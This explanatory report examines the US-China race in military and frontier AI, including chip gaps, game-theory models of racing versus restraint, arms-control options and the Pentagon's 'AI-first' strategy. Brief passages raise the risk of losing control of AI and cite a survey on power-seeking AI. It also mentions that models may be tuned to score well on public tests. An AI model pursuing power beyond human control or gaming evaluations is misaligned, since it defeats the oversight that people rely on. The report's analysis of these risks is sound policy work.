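# Racing with a rival over military AI while seeking arms control: the United States, China and the ways to slow the race

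## What are the rivals racing over, and what would deescalation mean?

The United States and China have the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each is building it into its armed forces while trying to outpace the other. In late September 2026 they also agreed to discuss its risks and benefits. The White House announced the dialogue, along with a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, after President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Washington. Days later, on 30 September, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic and autonomous systems across the US military. It is the first new command since Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

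The September agreement does not limit weapons or AI models, and nothing in it would prevent such a command. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi called for AI to stay under human control at all times, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported, while Chinese companies were releasing one strong model after another. Each government wants the advantage, and officials in both have voiced fears that the contest could lead to a war that neither side chose or to machines that neither can control.

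American officials now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound fake, and that he has said all US documents will use the new term. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI far beyond human ability, but the White House's "SI incidents" are incidents involving AI of any kind. When Hegseth named "superintelligence" among the causes of cheap precision strike, he was almost certainly talking about software that already exists. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the term, but a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respects the wording the American side has adopted, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

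### Three competitions under one name

In an arms race, each side adds military capability largely because the other does. AI fits this definition imperfectly, because companies build most of it to sell and would build much of it even if no rival state existed. It resembles an arms race in how governments reason. Each treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry, and what makes one feel safer makes the other feel less safe, a pattern known as the security dilemma. The phrase "the AI race" also conflates at least three contests, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another.

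One race is over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Winning it would mean fielding cheap weapons in great numbers, replacing losses quickly, and keeping the weapons effective when jamming cuts the link to a human operator. The usual evidence is the war in Ukraine, where drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times. But people still steer most of those drones, so the figure is better evidence of the importance of cheap drones than of autonomy. The cameras, batteries, motors and small processors in these weapons come from the same suppliers that serve consumer electronics, so a country with a large commercial manufacturing base starts with an advantage, regardless of how good its best chatbot is.

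Decision-support systems analyse information or propose targets and plans, while a person makes the decision. The best-known American case is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. Rivals want these systems because the side that finds a target, understands what it is seeing and settles on a response sooner can act before its opponent does. The overlap with civilian work is mostly in software. A program that sorts a company's documents needs only modest changes to sort intelligence reports. Anyone who proposes to limit such systems will have to deal with the fact that an outsider looking at a headquarters that uses one would see the same screens as before.

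The third competition is over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its prize is the largest and the hardest to define. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has argued that a "country of geniuses in a data center" may be close, and that tighter controls on China could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells frontier models and would gain from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, so its forecast warrants some skepticism. But part of the prize can already be measured. On a test of hacking ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A state with such an advantage can much more quickly find weaknesses in an opponent's networks and fix those in its own.

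Civilian and military AI are hard to separate because the same model can do both kinds of work. A model that checks a bank's code can also look for holes in a power grid's software. In June 2026 the Trump administration treated a commercial model much as it would a weapon, barring non-Americans from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* described both the ban and Anthropic's decision to switch the model off for everyone.

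People disagree about how long a lead in frontier AI would last. Developers in both countries have said that their models now speed up their research, which suggests that the leader could pull further ahead. But rivals can also catch up by learning from a model's answers, and some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them. A lead of a few months could decide a great deal if it keeps growing, but it would be only a temporary edge if the other side soon copies the advances.

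### Compute, and the size of the gap

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its answers improve, which takes enormous amounts of arithmetic. Developers use the same machines to serve users and test research ideas, so a laboratory short of chips falls behind in training, service and research. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

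China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this is not the decisive strength commentators often consider it, because power is of little use without advanced chips and memory, and China is far behind in both. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can carry out 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models. The Nvidia chip also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast.

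American export controls aim to preserve that difference by keeping the best chips from China. Chinese laboratories have worked around the controls, partly by renting machines in data centres elsewhere in Asia, though the US Commerce Department has recently tightened the rules on such rentals. American agencies also accuse the laboratories of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's skill without having to develop it from scratch. Several of the laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

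The most quoted estimate is that China's best models have trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023, with the delay ranging from four to 14 months. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability and measures how long Chinese models take to reach a score that an American model has already achieved. Because the average covers several years, it is a better guide to the overall pattern than to the current gap.

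*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the strongest Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month before, and it will grow by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears. This explains some of the abrupt swings in news coverage. Kimi K3, for example, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026), though the model itself had not become any worse.

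Government testers have found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. But an independent index showed the gap holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

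Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In an analysis that Hindustan Times reported, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Chinese laboratories may be training their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps unintentionally. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top models had closed "almost completely", but it was comparing scores, which Caixin Global (2026) gave as 2.7% apart, rather than measuring the gap in months. Two models can have similar scores and still be half a year apart if progress near the top is slow or if both already answer almost every question correctly.

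A fair estimate of the American lead in publicly available models is three to ten months, and the secret tests deserve more weight than the open ones. Trump's claim of a lead of "at least a year" is outside that range, but it could still be right about models that American companies have built and not released, which all of these comparisons leave out. The comparisons also don't measure military strength. An army that needs years to put new software into service will gain little from a seven-month lead, and Hegseth complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

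Russia and most other states matter far more in the first competition than in the third. Russia has no AI model near the frontier, but it has years of experience in a drone war, and Ukraine has at least as much. Turkey and Iran also build cheap drones. Britain and France have serious AI laboratories, but American developers have produced all of the most capable models since 2023. An agreement to restrain frontier AI could begin with two governments and a handful of companies, but one on autonomous weapons would need many more signatories to change much on the battlefield.

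### From a hotline to a treaty

Deescalation covers any step that makes war between the rivals less likely or slows the contest itself, and most such steps would leave both countries competing. The mildest are confidence-building measures, which are mostly voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduce misunderstandings without limiting weapons. The September channel is one of these, and the two sides could agree on it quickly partly because neither had to give up any capability. Its value will depend on details that were still missing when the White House announced it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

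Rules of use go further, restricting what states do with their weapons but letting them keep their arsenals. Two states might promise that a person will make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon, or that no autonomous system will fire on the other's ships in peacetime.

Arms control proper means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons, usually with verification, which is how each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Rules of use can count as arms control if they are firm enough, but the more familiar kind restricts the weapons themselves, for instance by banning autonomous weapons designed to attack people. Verification was never easy with missiles, even though they are large objects that inspectors can count. It can be harder with autonomous weapons, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their code.

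The most far-reaching form of deescalation would limit AI development itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a treaty among China and the members of NATO that would cap the compute used to train any one model. The cap would slow progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms would still improve models below the limit. The parties would then raise the cap in stages as the dangers came under control, but deciding when to raise it is difficult. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly dealt with a single state that wanted to leave. Finke proposes a fixed first period, after which a new international body would set the conditions for relaxing the cap. A state could still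 withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. This notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, to give the remaining parties time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

A country could also slow down by itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this "pacing", and argues that democracies can do it only up to the size of their lead, since beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. A lead of seven months would allow at most seven months of extra caution. On this reasoning, the American lead is a potential offramp, a step that lets a state slow or leave a competition without giving its rival the advantage. Trump, by contrast, thinks the United States should protect its lead by going faster.

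Qian doubts that the United States would ever reach the point of slowing down. On a visit to Washington, she heard from several people that the country should first get further ahead and would then feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

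## Why do rivals race when both fear the result?

The people in Washington who could not say how big a lead would be enough faced the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz traced it to the fact that no government above states can protect them from one another. Each state has to look after its own safety, usually by gaining power, and its neighbours then prepare for the worst. Herz argued that the competition for power continues because no state can ever feel entirely secure.

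The dilemma can arise even when nobody wants a war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, reasoned that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could threaten Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the Germans also knew that in any quarrel their trade and colonies would be at Britain's mercy. The hacking skill of frontier models creates the same problem because it can be used for both defence and attack.

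Scholars disagree about how constant the pressure to compete is. Jervis argues that it varies, because states with defensible borders, or with enough strength to survive being cheated, can wait and see what others do. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, a lasting agreement between Washington and Beijing would be a rare exception, whereas Jervis's view implies that the two governments could make one more likely by changing what each has to fear.

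### Fear or ambition

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares two explanations of how conflicts grow, which lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, fear drives both sides. One state punishes the other, expecting it to behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way, so under this model conciliation is the safer policy.

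In the deterrence model, one side is expansionist, so standing firm is safer than making concessions. The expansionist state takes a concession as proof that threats work, so it threatens and demands more. When the conceding state then decides to stand firm, the expansionist state may not believe it and may push far enough to start a war.

Suppose the United States stopped training larger models for six months. If Chinese leaders are building mainly because they fear American power, the pause would give them a reason to slow down. If they want to dominate, it would give them six months to catch up. New export controls would hold China back if its leaders want to dominate, but would confirm their fears if they are building mainly out of fear.

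Governments have made both mistakes. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that logic, a Soviet objection could only be a sign of guilt. The British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Jervis writes that they believed needless hostility had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A fearful rival is hard to tell from an aggressive one because either can be expected to build up arms and complain loudly.

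According to the handout, threats are safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, since it is probing for weakness. Concessions are more dangerous when the other state is strong, because it is more likely to think its threats produced them, and when they increase its ability to take more later. China is strong, and selling it advanced chips would add to its abilities for years, because a chip sold this year can keep training models. Both points favour caution about what to concede, even for someone who thinks Beijing is mostly afraid. They count less against steps that reassure China without giving it anything.

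### A game with two states

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, weighed whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

In a simple game that includes the missing option, two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

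| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does (in game theory, it "dominates"), and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would gain by racing. That state would restrain only if somebody imposed a penalty of more than one point for racing alone.

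Now suppose that a rushed AI system may harm the country that builds it, so that the lone racer gets only 2.5. A state that expects its rival to restrain now prefers to restrain as well, since 3 is more than 2.5. A state that expects its rival to race still prefers to race. Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains:

- Restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
- Racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*.

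Restraint does at least as well as racing when 1.5*p* is at least 1, so the probability *p* that the rival holds back must be at least two thirds. If *p* is 50%, a state should race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.25, compared with 2 for restraint. At 80% it should hold back, since restraint then yields 2.6 and racing 2.4. Jervis calls this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

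Punishment does much less in this second game, because neither state wants to race alone, but each lacks confidence that the other will hold back. A threat may even reduce that confidence if the rival takes it as a sign that the threatening state is about to race. Assurance can work by raising *p*, through inspections or visible restraint, or by reducing the harm from betrayal. If the lone restrainer gets 1.5 instead of 1, for example, the *p* needed for restraint falls from two thirds to one half.

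Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and the American argument over the hydrogen bomb shows why. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had such a large margin of safety that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. In effect, the two sides disagreed about how bad it would be for the United States to hold back alone.

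Rushed AI would probably also lower the payoff when both states race. If that payoff falls from 2 to 1.5, and the other numbers stay as they were in the second game, restraint again needs only even odds that the rival will hold back too. If it falls below 1, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Nobody has measured any of these payoffs, so the game cannot show which situation the United States and China are in. It does show that a small change in beliefs about the payoffs can turn a game in which each state races whatever the other does into one in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

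Rivals can also avoid a race if they face the same choice repeatedly, even with the original payoffs. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races for good. Cheating gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so it brings no net gain if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. But this only works if there are later rounds. A state that believes the winner of an AI race could dominate its rival permanently has little reason to care about later retaliation.

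Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of disaster. The model's equilibria are outcomes that neither firm can improve on by changing course alone. They find that racing is the only equilibrium when the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' continuing earnings are low, and that going slowly is the only equilibrium when these are high. In between, either can happen, and the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

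Greater danger does not always make rivals more cautious, though. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the risk continues even after firms stop advancing. Firms then hold back when the risk grows quickly with each further step. A severe but constant risk does not stop them, because they bear it whether or not they advance and have less of a future left to protect. A warning that AI is already very dangerous could therefore fail to slow a race, or even prolong it, unless it also showed that the next step would increase the danger.

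### Cutting corners to finish first

In the two-state game, safety enters only as a smaller payoff. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets the racers choose how safe to be. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each then picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

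A team with a capability of 0.9 that takes every precaution scores −0.1. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.1. The less able team builds the AI, with an 80% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At zero enmity, a team does not care which team succeeds, while at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

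The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning. Suppose one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because the system works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those victories are now less safe, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, and that gives

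*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Two bitter enemies, with enmity *e* and maximum capability *μ* both equal to 1, choose a safety level of one half. If enmity falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety. Maximum capability matters because it determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. When teams differ greatly in ability, cutting corners seldom changes who wins, so they do less of it.

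Information changes their behaviour. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak and takes more care if it is strong. When all capabilities are public, what counts is the gap between the top two teams. A leader far ahead can afford to be careful, but one with a close rival behind it cannot. Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

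| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The pattern in these percentages is useful, though they are not forecasts. In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Sharing information reduces the danger for the less hostile pair in the second row but increases it for the enemies in the third. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a larger field then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

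In this model the best score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a state half a point ahead wins about 62% of the time. If *m* is 10, it wins more than 99% of the time, so a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

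Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, and it also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and both cut safety sharply. When enmity and decisiveness are both high, the second effect is larger, so public information is more dangerous than private information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes safer once decisiveness (*m*) falls below 6. They also find that safety drops further when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

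American and Chinese developers are close, and outsiders publish estimates of the gap between them every few weeks. On this model, the combination of a small gap and frequent estimates of it is bad if a few months' lead would be decisive, but fairly good if the follower can soon copy whatever the leader does.

History gives the model some support. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". If Americans had known that they were hopelessly behind, they might have given up. But they could not check the boast, and US Air Force estimates put the Soviet Union far ahead, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked this and three other cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do not test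 it. They also concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined the same behaviour by having people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of the race ending after each further round. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. A game played by volunteers is very different from a national AI programme, but the finding suggests that the side that thinks it is losing is more likely to neglect safety.

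The finding that ignorance is safest is a poor guide for diplomats. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model move once, so they can use information only to decide whether a gamble is worth taking. The firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe can react to each other, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to maintain a slow pace. The United States and China watch each other year after year, and each would want to know early if the other sped up.

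### When power is shifting

Even if both governments had perfect information and wanted a deal, they could fail to make one because of the commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. If a new technology is about to shift the balance of power, the state that is losing ground may prefer to fight now, because it cannot rely on its rival to keep its promises once the rival is stronger.

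Suppose two evenly matched states are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 10 by fighting, so each can expect 40 from war and would prefer an even split. But one will soon have a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%. It could then expect 70 from war (80 minus the 10 lost by fighting) and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving at most 30 for the other. If the future matters much more than the present, and a war would settle the question for good, the other state does better to attack now, while it can still expect 40. Both would do better than war if the state getting the weapon promised to keep to an even split and did so, but no court could enforce that promise, and the state would later gain by breaking it.

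The same problem can wreck an AI agreement even without a war. During a pause, the leader may fear that the follower will catch up and then refuse to honour the terms, while the follower may fear that the leader will resume work whenever it chooses. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that in one illustrative scenario a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if only the leader stopped. In this model, mutual restraint benefits both countries, but each is tempted to advance in secret, so an agreement lasts only while both have enough time to respond to a breach.

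Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. A state that complies today may want something different in five years, and inspection gives warning of such a change but does not prevent it. Breaking a large bargain into small exchanges also helps, because each side risks little at any one step and can see whether the other has kept its word. This works for AI only as long as no single step could be decisive.

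### Three risks, and the case for staying ahead

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States should avoid provoking a race to superintelligence, in the researchers' narrow sense of the word, for three reasons. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war by speeding up military automation, making the balance of power harder to judge and raising fears that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or people might lose control of AI altogether, in which case it would hardly matter who had built it.

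Most of the argument depends on loss of control, the least familiar of these dangers. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to make AI pursue the goals they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time to solve it, draw money and people away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation harder. A race would also give the least cautious competitor the most influence over the outcome. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey is evidence of serious concern in the field, but it does not measure how much a race would add to the danger.

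The opposing case is that falling behind a hostile state would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead. He feared, among other things, that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Like Amodei, he thought a lead could provide time to work on safety. He also wanted the United States to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

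Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China doesn't attack before the United States reaches superintelligence. Washington must then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it without intolerable harm. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States. And a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to make AI safer, which they doubt the Trump administration would do.

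The case against racing is also weak where it relies on the risk that the United States will lose, because a country that does not race can lose too. That risk counts against racing only if American racing is what makes China race, as the spiral model claims. The argument that racing could lead to war depends partly on the same claim.

A rough calculation shows what each side has to assume. In it, racing raises a country's chance of reaching superintelligence first from 20% to 60% and brings a 15% chance of catastrophe, the figure that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes for states that race instead of pausing. The calculation uses Armstrong and colleagues' scores, which are 1 for winning safely, 0 for catastrophe and 1 − *e* for a rival's safe victory.

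If the rival would proceed safely when left alone, racing is worth 0.85 × (1 − 0.4*e*) and restraint is worth 1 − 0.8*e*. The two are equal when *e* is about 0.33, so in this case a government should race only if it thinks a rival's victory would be more than about a third as bad as a catastrophe. Most American officials would judge a rival's victory to be that bad if they expected it to bring permanent rule by a hostile dictatorship.

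If the rival will race anyway and run the same 15% risk, restraint is worth only 0.85 × (1 − 0.8*e*). That is less than racing is worth whenever enmity is above zero, because holding back no longer reduces the risk. The argument for staying ahead is most convincing in this case.

But two racers may well be more dangerous than one, because each fears the other. If a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 30%, restraint is again the better choice unless *e* is above about 0.38. The case against racing can therefore hold even if China never slows down, provided that American competition makes the contest considerably more reckless. The case is much stronger if China would slow down in return. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence and could still be provoked into it. Aschenbrenner's plan makes most sense if China will push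 for superintelligence whatever the United States does.

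## How has the rivalry shaped American and Chinese strategy?

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has already chosen to race. In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered every part of the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that speed would win it. He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

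Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, he was accepting a lower safety level for a better chance of winning. His instruction applies both to office chatbots, where this trade may be sensible because a bad answer usually does little harm, and to software that helps choose targets.

### The "AI-first" armed forces

The strategy set up seven projects and gave each a single leader and six months to produce a first demonstration. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for everything from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons within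 hours. Project Grant concerns deterrence. The last two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are mostly for office work.

Hegseth's purchasing rules may matter more than the projects. He wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and has made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The deadline is meant to prevent slow adoption from wasting a lead in frontier AI, but it leaves little time for testing. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so suppliers cannot add their own restrictions.

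GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. By May 2026 it had 1.3 million users, who had sent it 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That averages about 44 prompts per user, or roughly two a week, so many users had probably done little more than try it.

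Use of GenAI.mil has since increased. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the platform by September, and that about 500,000 were using generative AI almost every day. When Trump returned to office, only about 80,000 people in the department used such tools. A day after Harper's report, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, put the number of users in a single week above Harper's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the officials were counting different groups.

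Most of this is paperwork, and the number of users is a poor measure of fighting power. But the department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where staff do intelligence and operational work. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he was worried about a shortage of compute. The armed forces need the same chips as the companies that supply their models.

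### A command without its money

In the January strategy, Hegseth described the United States as the leader in military AI. But his Department of War described the country as behind when it argued for more drones. In *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, the department wrote that adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States has been slow to field its own. Both descriptions can be true, since the first is mainly about software and the second about manufacturing, but the department drew the same conclusion from both. The figure of millions is also a poor measure of China's lead because it covers every adversary and every kind of unmanned system.

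The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to close the gap. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like the Army's or Navy's to develop and buy equipment. Hegseth's reasoning comes from Ukraine, where he thinks the ability to adapt has mattered more than any one type of drone. A smaller team, Project Agincourt, will spend the first year bringing soldiers, engineers and companies together to test equipment and change it quickly. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026) reported that the testing would happen in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

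The target date for establishing the command is 1 October 2027, but Congress has to pass legislation first. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a similar command in its defence policy bill, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported signs of doubt from the head of the House Armed Services Committee. It also described a memo of 3 December under which the department would choose a commander for Trump to nominate by early January.

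Some of the criticism is about design. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst in Washington, pointed out that combatant commands normally run operations rather than buy equipment. He would prefer something like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them to the services. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, he thinks it would be a very bad idea for a distant headquarters to take over everyone's drone operations, because drones have to work closely with the forces around them.

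Money is the larger obstacle. For the 2027 budget year the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) showed that only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. Officials said that reconciliation money was more flexible and suited a fast-changing technology.

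Congress has not provided the money the Pentagon wanted for the group. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* gives the group $1 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives it an additional $3 billion, spread across the military services. Even if the Senate's money comes on top of the original $1 billion, the group would get about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted.

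House appropriators called the plan to rely on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The reconciliation package was also supposed to provide $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The House passed a budget resolution with $60 billion for defence, mainly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, but the Senate had not acted on it by October, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). In December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option, but he still hoped to find the money by other means, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

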